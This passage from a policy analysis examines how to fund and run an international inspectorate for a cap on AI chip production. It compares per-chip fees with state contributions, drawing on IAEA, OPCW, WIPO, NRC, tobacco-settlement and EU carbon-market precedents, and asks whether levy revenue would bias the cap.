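Neither withheld payments nor forfeited deposits will deter a state that expects to escape detection, so a cap would need inspectors. A small fee on chips could pay for them. If a cap halved output, an inspectorate with the budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would cost about $23 per H100-equivalent, which would sell for around $18,000. The better reason for a fee is that it would be more reliable than contributions from states. The IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons both ran short of cash in 2026, mostly because their largest contributors paid late or not at all. Chipmakers could not fall behind if they had to pay before selling each chip. However, about two-thirds of the money would come from one company, Nvidia, and a fee on new chips would raise nothing if production stopped.

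### The inspectors' work

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors could track AI chips, mainly with methods from nuclear treaties. At a chip factory, instruments on the machines would record output, and monitors at the exits would look for undeclared shipments. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and its owner would report its location to an international registry. At a data centre, inspectors would pick identifiers at random from the registry and ask to see those chips. They would also look for undeclared chips and hidden rooms, and watch owners destroy old chips.

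The registry would start with large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, partly because it looked only for large ones.

Inspectors would also need help to find secret data centres. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated nuclear sites that turned out to be undeclared: Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. In the first three, it learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. Even a well-funded chip inspectorate would depend on the United States and a few other governments for such tips.

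### What inspection might cost

Nobody seems to have published a total cost for an international verification body. Baker compares AI inspections with nuclear ones on three measures: the number of inspections, the number of items inspectors examine relative to the size of the world economy, and the output lost to interruptions. On each measure, Baker estimates that the burden for AI would be either lower than for nuclear inspections or less than ten times higher, but warns that the calculations are extremely rough.

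Random checks keep the work manageable. Suppose the registry lists *N* chips and a cheat has secretly moved *M* of them. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors have to make about this many checks:

checks = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

Companies will have bought roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. With that many chips, inspectors would need 11,500 checks a year to have a 90% chance of catching someone who had moved 10,000 of them, 115,000 checks if the number was 1,000, and 1.15 million if it was 100. Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 165,000 items and seals a year. A treaty concerned with clusters of 1,000 chips would therefore need somewhat less checking than the IAEA already does, while one concerned with clusters of 100 would need about seven times as much. *How to Catch a GPU* also predicts that enforcement will become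 more expensive as dangerous AI systems need less computing power, because more people could then break the rules.

Inspections would also interrupt the data centres' work. If each check took 100 chips out of use for a day, as Baker assumes, owners would lose about 0.06% of their computing to 115,000 checks.

The IAEA's spending gives a rough idea of what an international verification body would cost. The agency budgeted €171.4 million (about $200 million) for verification in 2026 (IAEA, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). Around 800 inspectors carry out about 3,000 inspections and other field checks a year, so each costs roughly $65,000, including laboratories and analysis.

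Some proposals for AI would need inspectors to be present all the time, at least at first. Keeping one inspector on duty day and night takes about five people. The highest estimate Baker cites for the number of large data centres worldwide is 1,000, which would require about 5,000 inspectors. If each cost $250,000 a year, the total would be about $1.25 billion a year.

The table spreads three possible budgets over a cap of 22 million H100-equivalents a year.

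| Inspectorate | Yearly cost | Charge per H100-equivalent | Share of an $18,000 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same spending as the IAEA's on verification | $200 million | $9 | 0.05% |
| Same as the IAEA's whole regular budget | $500 million | $23 | 0.13% |
| Whole IAEA budget plus resident inspectors at 1,000 data centres | $1.75 billion | $80 | 0.4% |

Even the most expensive version would take less than a tenth of the levy revenue in the low estimate.

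### How governments pay nuclear inspectors

The IAEA's members owe contributions under a scale adapted from the UN's. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets a base rate of 25% for the United States, the largest payer, compared with 22% at the UN. The agency calculates the cost of nuclear inspections separately because many members used to get a discount on it. That discount has nearly ended, and the members that still get one pay 88% of their normal share.

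The regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, the same as in 2025. The agency had asked for enough to keep up with inflation, but members refused, which cut its plans by €51 million over two years. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a column from a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, traces such limits to the 1980s, when a group of large, mostly Western contributors began to hold down budgets across the UN system, regardless of what each body's work required.

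The United States and China are together responsible for 45% of the IAEA's budget, and APLN reports that both increasingly pay late. In May 2026 members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 total, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) from the European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS. In June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that it could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not yet paid for the year, according to EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The agency also ran short of money in 2023, but members caught up the following year.

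An IAEA member loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind on its dues, so a government can withhold money for a long time without formal penalty. Governments can also pay separately for the work they like. The agency's plans for 2026 include €187.6 million of activities that depend on this voluntary funding, equal to 42% of the regular budget. APLN warns that this could give donors too much influence over the agency's priorities.

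### The chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a much smaller budget, €83 million, and is in worse trouble. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members in November 2026 that a quarter of the money was missing. She had already told staff that the organisation would pause its operations in December.

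The United States owes most of the missing money. The OPCW also uses an adapted UN scale, under which the United States is charged the largest share, followed by China and Japan. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reproduces a letter in which weapons experts say the United States owes $17 million for 2026, a fifth of a budget it had voted for. That equals about 20 minutes of Nvidia's revenue, and a charge of less than $1 per H100-equivalent would raise it.

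The shortage may halt the destruction of the remaining chemical weapons left over from the Assad government in Syria. Inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of these weapons in May, and Syrian teams had destroyed just over half of them by September. The OPCW has long relied on voluntary contributions for its Syrian missions, according to an older congressional brief hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying such weapons.

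Erath blames the American arrears on general scepticism in Washington about international organisations. Dissatisfaction with the inspectors does not seem to be the cause, since Stricker (2026) points out in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had itself identified the two agencies concerned as directly advancing American security. When inspectors depend on yearly payments, an unrelated dispute can stop their work.

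### The wider UN shortage

The UN has the same two largest contributors, so its cash crisis has hit at the same time. According to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), the United States owes 22% of the UN's $3.45 billion regular budget for 2026 and China owes 20%. Most of the American debt of $4.26 billion is for peacekeeping. Part of it built up because national legislatures can refuse to pay the full agreed share. Congress capped the American share of peacekeeping costs at 25% in 1994, and the UN now charges 26.15%.

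The UN's 2026 budget abolished 2,900 posts, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The UN also had to return unspent money to its members, even if the money was unspent only because it had never arrived. *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that this rule ended in June. Even so, *'UN risks going broke by August end'* (Louis, 2026) reports that UN officials warned cash could run out by the end of August.

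### Bodies that live on fees

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, gets more than 90% of its income from fees and only a few per cent from member states' contributions. An inventor who wants patents in many countries can file a single international application for a basic fee of 1,330 Swiss francs, and WIPO receives more than 270,000 of these applications a year. Because applicants pay around the time they file, WIPO does not have to wait for parliaments to approve the money. Its income has also been steady. International patent applications fell by only about 5% in the severe recession of 2009.

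This independence makes WIPO harder for governments to control. In 2012 American lawmakers learned that WIPO had sent computers to North Korea and Iran. Congress could apply little financial pressure, because the United States contributed only about $1 million a year. A UN committee later found that the shipments had not broken sanctions.

National nuclear regulators are a closer comparison than WIPO, because inventors choose to use WIPO, whereas chip companies might prefer to avoid inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has recovered most of its budget from the companies it licenses since the early 1990s. Owners pay around $5 million a year for each working power reactor, plus hourly fees for some of the regulator's work. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation also recovers nearly all its costs from industry. These fees are compulsory, so a company cannot punish a strict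 inspector by refusing to pay.

The NRC's income has been fairly stable, but the fees became a heavier burden for the remaining plants as others closed. In 2019 Congress limited the yearly fee per reactor. Fees have not protected the NRC from politics. Congress still approves its budget each year, and in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

The NRC has not always been strict with the industry, either. In 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run for several weeks past the date the agency had proposed for a safety inspection. When the plant finally shut down, workers found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. The NRC would have collected its fees either way, so sympathy with the industry is a more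 likely cause than dependence on fees, and that sympathy can also develop in a regulator that taxpayers fund.

Countries that declared chemical weapons had to pay the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to verify that the weapons were destroyed. The OPCW billed them afterwards, and late payment contributed to a cash shortage in the early 2000s. A chip inspectorate should therefore collect its fees in advance.

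### One company instead of two governments

A fee would spare the inspectorate from asking parliaments for money every year and put the cost on the industry that makes inspections necessary. But the cost would be concentrated. Given its market share, Nvidia would owe about two-thirds of a fee on new chips, a larger share than the United States and China together owe the IAEA.

But a company is easier to bill than a government. If the registry issued an identifier only after the fee arrived, Nvidia could not legally sell a chip without paying. Nvidia would have no reason to give up an $18,000 sale to avoid a $23 charge.

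Governments could still interfere with a verification body funded by a chip fee. The US government could forbid American companies to pay, or the Chinese government could refuse to let factories there register their chips. The fee would protect inspectors from neglect and budget disputes, but not from a powerful government determined to stop them, which would probably be trying to end the cap as well.

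The fee would also cost Americans more than ordinary contributions would. If it fell on the owners of installed chips, and American owners paid a portion equal to their country's recent 72% share of AI computing power, they would pay $360 million a year toward a $500 million budget. At the IAEA's base rate, the US government would owe $125 million. The fee would not need a new appropriation each year, but Congress might be reluctant to approve it in the first place.

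Some governments would miss the influence that yearly budgets give them. At the IAEA, the G77, a coalition of developing countries, uses budget talks to argue that promoting peaceful nuclear technology deserves as much weight as safety and inspections (G77, 2026). Such influence would matter even more to the United States and China, because inspectors would enter their most valuable data centres. Both countries would want some way to restrain a body that asked for too much access or guarded secrets badly.

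Members could control spending without being able to cut off the income. For example, they could vote on a spending limit every three years. If they failed to agree, the old limit would continue and rise with inflation. A dissatisfied government could then block new activities but could not stop existing inspections by refusing to vote.

### Paying for inspections when few chips are made

A fixed fee on each new chip would raise less money as the cap tightened, but the inspectors' work would not shrink with it. They would still have to check chips from earlier years, and higher chip prices would make smuggling more tempting.

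They could adjust the fee each year to cover their budget, as the oil pollution funds do. But that would fail if states halted production, when inspectors might be needed most. A yearly fee on every registered chip would be safer. The table shows how each method would work for a $500 million budget, starting with 53 million H100-equivalents already installed and ignoring chips that wear out.

| New chips that year | Income from a fixed $23 fee | Fee per new chip needed | Fee per registered chip needed |
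|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | $506 million | $23 | $7 |
| 5 million | $115 million | $100 | $9 |
| None | Nothing | Impossible | $9 |

A yearly charge of $7 to $9 per chip is too small to give owners much reason to hide chips. Owners would have to pay it at the start of each year to keep a chip's registration valid, and the inspectorate would not need high chip production to pay its staff. A yearly charge needs a reliable registry, though, so a fee on new chips would be more practical in the first years.

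The inspection fee should be separate from the much larger levy on scarcity rent. States might argue for years about how to share tens of billions of dollars, and funding for inspections should not have to wait for the outcome. A separate fee would also continue to raise money if weak demand eliminated the rent.

### Reserves and backstops

The IAEA's cash reserve is too small to cover its members' unpaid contributions. The agency has proposed raising the reserve to one-twelfth of its regular budget, or about €37 million, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026). Members owed more than three times that amount, €124.2 million, in May. A chip inspectorate could build a much larger reserve by charging $46 instead of $23 per H100-equivalent in its first two years. This would raise about $1 billion extra, enough to fund two years of inspections with no other income.

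Member states could promise to contribute if the reserve fell below one year's spending. The United States and China would probably owe the most under any scale for these contributions, so the inspectorate could again be left waiting for the same late payers. It could take overdue contributions from states' deposits against cheating, if states had already paid them. A country that fell behind would then have to top up its deposit or lose its vote.

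Governments would have to pay the start-up costs, because inspectors would need to register existing chips and test their equipment before the first capped chips went on sale. Baker notes that researchers still have to develop ways to inspect AI hardware without exposing companies' data and software. If governments lent the inspectorate $1 billion for this work, it could repay them over five years by adding about $9 to the fee on each new H100-equivalent, ignoring interest.

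The inspectorate would also need limits on voluntary contributions. If the United States paid for extra inspections in China, Beijing would have good reason to doubt the inspectors' neutrality. Donors could still give to a general fund, as long as they could not choose which country or company the inspectors visited.

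## Would living off the rents distort the cap?

People who lived on the proceeds of a chip levy would want the cap that raises the most money, which would rarely be the safest one. They could press governments to set the wrong cap, to keep it after the danger had passed, or to enforce it in ways that protected their income. Governments have faced similar temptations. In 2003, 37 American states took a cigarette company's side in a dispute over a court bond because the company was about to pay them, and the European Union has sold carbon permits early to raise cash. But Americans kept smoking less, and the EU tightened its cap on emissions in the same period. A cap that nobody profits from might also have too few defenders to survive.

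### The cap that raises the most money

In the invented market, buyers pay 60 − 4*Q* thousand dollars for a chip that costs 10 thousand to make, so the yearly rent in billions of dollars is

rent = (50 − 4*Q*) × *Q*

| Cap | Price per chip | Rent | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | $48,000 | $114 billion | $18 billion |
| 6.25 million | $35,000 | $156 billion | $78 billion |
| 8 million | $28,000 | $144 billion | $128 billion |
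| 12.5 million (no effect) | $10,000 | none | $313 billion |

The rent peaks at 6.25 million chips. An uncapped monopolist would choose the same output, because it has the same interests as a fund that takes the whole rent.

If the safe cap is 3 million chips, recipients would gain $42 billion a year by loosening it to 6.25 million. More than half of that gain would come from the first extra million chips. Buyers would gain another $60 billion, so both groups would lobby for the looser cap. If 8 million chips would be safe, recipients would gain $12 billion by tightening the cap to 6.25 million, but buyers would lose $50 billion and resist, so an overly strict cap would have less support than an unsafe one.

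Growing demand would add to the pressure to raise the cap. If buyers wanted twice as many chips at every price, the cap that raises the most money would double from 6.25 million to 12.5 million chips. Keeping the cap at 6.25 million would still raise more than before demand grew, but $78 billion a year less than the higher cap would.

Gordon and Patel describe a similar conflict in ordinary taxes on AI, where a tax heavy enough to slow AI shrinks its own base. A cap with a levy avoids this only if the people who set the cap ignore the revenue.

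The direction of the bias depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*. With the demand curve from the revenue estimate, a levy on scarcity rent can raise the most money when the cap has raised the price to *e*/(*e* − 1) times its uncapped level. If *e* is 2, this happens when the cap cuts output to a quarter of its uncapped level, which doubles the price. If *e* is 1 or less, revenue has no peak, and every further cut in output raises more money.

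If a cap halved output, recipients would therefore gain from tightening it in all three of the estimate's scenarios. Even in the low case, the scarcity rent would rise from $83 billion at half of normal output to $100 billion at a quarter. At a tenth, it would fall to $86 billion, so recipients would want a looser cap. A complete halt would raise nothing at any elasticity, so the conflict between money and safety would be greatest when the danger was serious enough to call for a halt.

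### Recipients who buy chips or share the danger

A state that buys many chips also cares about their price. If the United States received half the rent and bought 72% of the chips, a higher price would cost its buyers more than its treasury gained. If money were its only concern, the United States would want no cap. China, if it received half the rent and bought 10% of the chips, would do best financially with a cap of about 6.9 million chips.

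The more of the harm from chips a recipient bears, the tighter the cap it would choose. Suppose each chip causes $38,000 of expected harm worldwide and costs $10,000 to make. The best cap is then 3 million chips, because the last chip is worth $48,000 to its buyer, equal to the harm plus the production cost. A recipient that collected the whole rent and bought no chips would choose 5.8 million if it bore a tenth of the harm, and 3.9 million if it bore half. If it bore all the harm, it would choose 1.5 million, which is too tight because it would ignore what buyers lose when fewer chips are sold.

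A state with equal shares of the rent, the purchases and the harm would choose a cap of 3 million. A state with unequal shares would choose that cap only if the differences happened to cancel out. A government that doubts the danger will act as if its share of the harm were zero.

### Cigarette money

In 1998, four tobacco companies settled lawsuits with 46 American states by agreeing to pay them every year, with no end date. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General put the total at about $206 billion through 2025. The payments depend mainly on cigarette sales, so the states earn more when people smoke more.

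In March 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris, which made just over half of the settlement payments to the states, to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond, and it warned that it might miss its next settlement payment of $2.5 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris* reports that California alone stood to lose $330.7 million. The attorneys general of 37 states asked the judge to lower the bond. They said they were protecting "innocent third parties" who relied on state programmes, and more than half of the settlement money did go to public health that year, but they were still helping a cigarette company in court.

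The judge cut the bond to $6.8 billion. By then 16 other states had passed laws limiting such bonds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Slashes Philip Morris’ Appeal Bond*.

Many states and counties also borrowed against their future payments by selling bonds. About $36 billion of these bonds were outstanding in 2014, according to ProPublica's *Investors Haul in Nearly Half the Tobacco Settlement Cash*. In principle, borrowing should have made governments care less about cigarette sales, because only settlement money could repay the bonds and investors would bear the loss if people smoked less. But governments that had kept part of the income still had a stake in sales. ProPublica's *How One New York County Fell Into the Tobacco Debt Trap* describes investors pressing local governments to rescue bonds that had gone bad.

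Borrowing against tobacco settlement income may have weakened states' anti-smoking programmes. *Tobacco Cessation Quitline Spending in 2005 and 2006* found that states that had sold some or all of this income spent less per person on quitlines, the telephone lines that help smokers quit. Johnson, Kioko and Abbas found a similar pattern in 2013 for overall anti-tobacco spending. States had a financial reason to spend less, since *State tobacco control expenditures and tax paid cigarette sales* links such spending to lower sales. But a state that has sold its settlement income no longer has it to spend on quitlines, and states that borrowed in this way may already have been short of money, so neither finding shows that any state wanted people to smoke.

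Any attempt by states to protect cigarette sales failed. Octus' *Smoke Signals From Buckeye Tobacco April Payment Underscore Sectorwide Scarcity* reports that sales fell by 27% between 2015 and 2021, from 12.5 billion packs to 9.1 billion. The $222.6 million Ohio received in 2025 was its lowest payment since the payments began, and the state authority that had borrowed against them had to draw on its reserves. *Tobacco bonds see first default after Nassau County skips principal payment* (Lerner, 2026) reports that a corporation set up by Nassau County, New York, skipped a principal payment in June 2026, the first default on a tobacco bond.

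### Europe's extra carbon permits

The EU's carbon market caps emissions from power stations, factories and some transport. Companies need a permit for each tonne they emit, and governments auction more than half of the permits. The EU has taken surplus permits off the market and put them in a reserve to support the price.

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed selling €20 billion of permits from this reserve to help pay for REPowerEU, its plan to stop buying Russian fuel. The carbon price fell by 10% that day. Denmark objected that the plan treated the market as a "printing press" for money, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder, and about a dozen countries backed a Danish alternative. *Financing REPowerEU*, an unsigned paper from governments opposed to the plan, warned that the sale would set a precedent for selling permits the EU would otherwise cancel, and that the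 lower price would leave less money for climate projects overall. Sandbag's *RePowerEU financing plan shows how market makes decarbonisation harder* estimated that the Commission's design and a rival one from national governments would each add between 116 and 144 million permits to the market.

The objectors largely won. The EU raised €12 billion by selling permits meant for its Innovation Fund, which supports clean technology, and €8 billion by selling permits that governments would otherwise have auctioned between 2027 and 2030. This gave companies more permits early on but would leave fewer to sell later. The second set of sales reached its €8 billion target on 22 June 2026, after 111 million permits had sold at an average of about €72, according to the European Commission's *Suspension of auctioning of Member States Recovery and Resilience Facility allowances* (2026).

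The drawback of aiming for a fixed sum is that a lower price means selling more permits. Raising €20 billion takes 250 million permits at €80 each, but 333 million at €60. According to the European Commission's *Revised 2025 and 2026 EU ETS auction calendars published* (2025), officials adjusted the number on sale to recent prices and the revenue already raised.

A chip fund with fixed commitments could do more damage. Suppose it owed states $100 billion a year, which a cap of 2.5 million chips would just cover in the invented market. If weaker demand lowered what buyers would pay by $10,000 a chip, the same cap would raise only $75 billion. Raising $100 billion again would require doubling the cap to 5 million. If demand fell any further, no cap would raise $100 billion.

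The Commission was planning another round of permit sales before the REPowerEU sales had ended. In March 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised an "Investment Booster" financed by 400 million permits. Bloomberg's *EU Designs €30 Billion Carbon Market Tool to Avoid Permit Deluge* (2026) says the Commission planned to spread out the sales to avoid sudden price moves.

In July, the booster became part of a wider reform proposal that would also lower the emissions cap more slowly after 2030. *Out of balance* (Graichen, Gores and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the reform would raise about €170 billion (33%) more auction revenue from power stations and factories by 2050. The supply of permits in the 2030s would be 35% more than the EU's climate target allows.

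Revenue was probably not the main reason for the looser cap. Dwyer (2026), in *Q&A*, reports that the Commission said it wanted to "bring relief to industry" and that ten countries had called the carbon market an "existential risk" to some industries. In this case, the companies that paid for permits seem to have pushed harder for loosening than the governments that received the money.

### Limits that tightened despite the revenue

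In 2023, while arranging the REPowerEU sales, the EU agreed to lower its emissions cap about twice as fast, by 4.3% a year instead of 2.2%, rising to 4.4% from 2028. Governments had a lot of revenue at stake, since the auctions raised about €43 billion in 2025. But they had little reason to fear losing it, because the carbon price had risen tenfold between 2017 and 2021 as permits became scarcer. Tightening the cap could bring in more money, as it could with a chip levy when demand is inelastic.

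The American tax on ozone-depleting chemicals is a harder test, because ending production would end the revenue. The tax was in force in 1992 when President George H. W. Bush moved the deadline for ending most production from 2000 to the end of 1995. But even in its best year, the tax raised less than a tenth of 1% of federal revenue, and no agency depended on it. A chip levy could matter much more to a smaller government. If Taiwan kept $8 billion a year from the levy, it would equal perhaps 8% of the central government's budget.

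Washington's 25% tariff on Nvidia's H200 chips bound for China is the closest example from AI, but a weak one. In November 2026 the US government issued tighter export rules, and Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The prospect of tariff revenue had not prevented the tighter rules, but the government had little to lose. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that very few of the chips had reached China by July. Nvidia also gave up the sales while it still had American approval, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

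### Ending the cap and enforcing it

Suppose researchers found a way to make powerful AI safe, and the cap no longer served a purpose. If a cap of 5 million chips were lifted, buyers would gain $262.5 billion a year and the recipients of the rents would lose $150 billion. Buyers could afford to compensate the recipients, but the recipients would have a strong incentive to dispute the evidence that the danger was over, or to hold out for more money. Congress ended America's tobacco quotas only by buying out the people who owned or used them.

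Revenue would also affect which violations a fund wanted inspectors to find. With a cap of 3 million chips, a factory that secretly made 200,000 extra and paid no levy would lower the price of every chip by $800. A fund that took the whole rent would lose $2.4 billion, so it would want inspectors to find the extra chips. If the factory paid the levy on them, the fund would gain $5 billion and might prefer that inspectors ignored them.

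The tobacco settlement gave states a similar interest in policing cigarette makers that had not joined it. States had to enforce laws that made those companies set money aside for future lawsuits, or risk losing part of their settlement payments. According to Octus, arbitrators found in 2025 that Ohio had enforced its law diligently from 2005 to 2007, which could bring the state another $25.6 million. These laws stop outsiders from undercutting companies that pay for the harm of smoking, but they also give states a stake in the paying companies' market share.

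Harmless substitutes would also threaten the fund. For example, a chip that could run only approved AI models would not need a cap. If it reduced what buyers would pay for ordinary chips by $20,000 each, the rent at a cap of 5 million would fall from $150 billion to $50 billion. That loss would give the fund's recipients a reason to argue that the new chip was dangerous. American states are in a similar position with e-cigarettes, which tobacco settlement payments do not cover. Between 2017 and 2023, the number of adults who smoked only cigarettes fell by 6.8 million, while the number who used only e-cigarettes rose by 7.2 million. Many states have taxed or restricted e-cigarettes, but they also had a health reason to do so, since many teenagers had started using them.

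### Safeguards and their record

The most direct safeguard is to let a body with no share of the revenue set the cap. But under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead the council that sets the cap and would probably also demand the largest payments.

Most rich countries use this safeguard for money, by leaving interest rates to an independent central bank. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, although countries that dislike inflation may be more likely to create such banks. But independence can be short-lived. Indiana gave its anti-smoking programmes to a board that its founders wanted to keep "free from outside political influences", according to *A Decade of Sustaining Best Practices for Tobacco Control*. The legislature abolished the board in 2011.

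Automatic rules can change too. The EU's carbon reserve cancels any permits it holds above 400 million, so no government can sell them later. In April 2026 the Commission proposed ending the cancellations, according to the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*.

Payments fixed in advance would remove each recipient's interest in the size of the cap. Under the tobacco buyout, for example, farmers received the same sum however much tobacco Americans later bought. If payments are fixed, however, the fund would have to cover any shortfall in revenue, which could give it a reason to loosen the cap. The treaty should therefore require the fund to reduce payments when revenue falls short, and forbid it to sell extra quotas.

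An endowment would further weaken the temptation to loosen the cap. If the fund invested its revenue and paid out 3% of its total value each year, loosening the cap to raise an extra $10 billion would add only $300 million to the next year's payments. Norway manages its oil money in roughly this way. The endowment has smoothed the country's income, but the government still supports drilling.

The EU's Innovation Fund had no such cushion, because it received a set number of permits and its income moved with their price. The European Court of Auditors' *Key facts and findings* (2026) concluded that uncertainty about money had slowed the fund's work. The European Commission (2026) replied that the set number of permits made the fund's budget predictable enough. The Commission expected the fund to receive about €40 billion by 2030 if permits sold for €75, but only €32 billion if they sold for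 €60. An endowment's main drawback for a chip treaty is its slow start. If it saved $68 billion a year, the middle estimate, it would have only about $2 billion to pay out after the first year, too little to win over a reluctant state.

Equal rebates would go to people who would themselves suffer in a catastrophe, so those people should be more cautious than an agency that considers only the revenue. But people who get used to a yearly cheque resist losing it. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. When Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half in 2016 to help close a budget gap, the decision divided the state's politics for years. Governments that had to halt chip production might face the same anger.

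Expiry dates have worked in a narrow sense. The REPowerEU sales had to stop by 31 August 2026, or earlier if they reached their target, and the Commission suspended the €8 billion part on the day that part reached its target. But by then the Commission had already promised the Investment Booster. A chip treaty should set an expiry date for the payments, not the cap, because the cap could otherwise lapse while the danger remained.

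### Revenue creates defenders

Without revenue, a cap would depend for support on people who fear a disaster that may never happen, while chipmakers and their customers would feel its costs every day. A levy would give some governments and citizens a more immediate reason to defend the cap. California's carbon market may be an example. In 2025 the state legislature extended it to 2045 and promised $1 billion a year of the proceeds to a high-speed railway, so the railway's supporters now have a reason to defend the market.

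Money does not always buy support, though. The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* lists Poland and Hungary among 13 countries that benefit from a modernisation fund, which received more than €6 billion from the carbon market in 2024. Yet both were among the ten countries that called the market an existential risk. Their companies have to buy permits, and that cost may well matter more than the grants.

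Canada returned most of the revenue from its carbon charge on fuel to households, but the charge became so unpopular that the government scrapped it in 2025, just before an election. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found in 2022 that many Canadians underestimated their rebates. A chip dividend might be more popular, since most voters never buy an AI chip and would notice the payment more than higher chip prices.

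These defenders would still prefer the cap that raises the most money, but they would fight much harder to keep a cap than to loosen it. With a cap of 3 million chips, they would lose $114 billion a year if it were abolished and gain at most $42 billion if it were loosened.

A distorted cap could also be far better than none. Suppose again that each chip does $38,000 of expected harm. The revenue-maximising cap of 6.25 million chips would leave the world $21 billion a year worse off than the best cap of 3 million, counting the chips' value to buyers, their cost and the harm they do. Having no cap would leave it about $180 billion a year worse off than the best cap.

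That comparison assumes every chip adds the same amount of danger. But the danger might instead come from crossing a threshold, such as the computing power needed to build an AI that nobody could control. If that threshold were 5 million chips a year, a cap of 6.25 million would give little protection.
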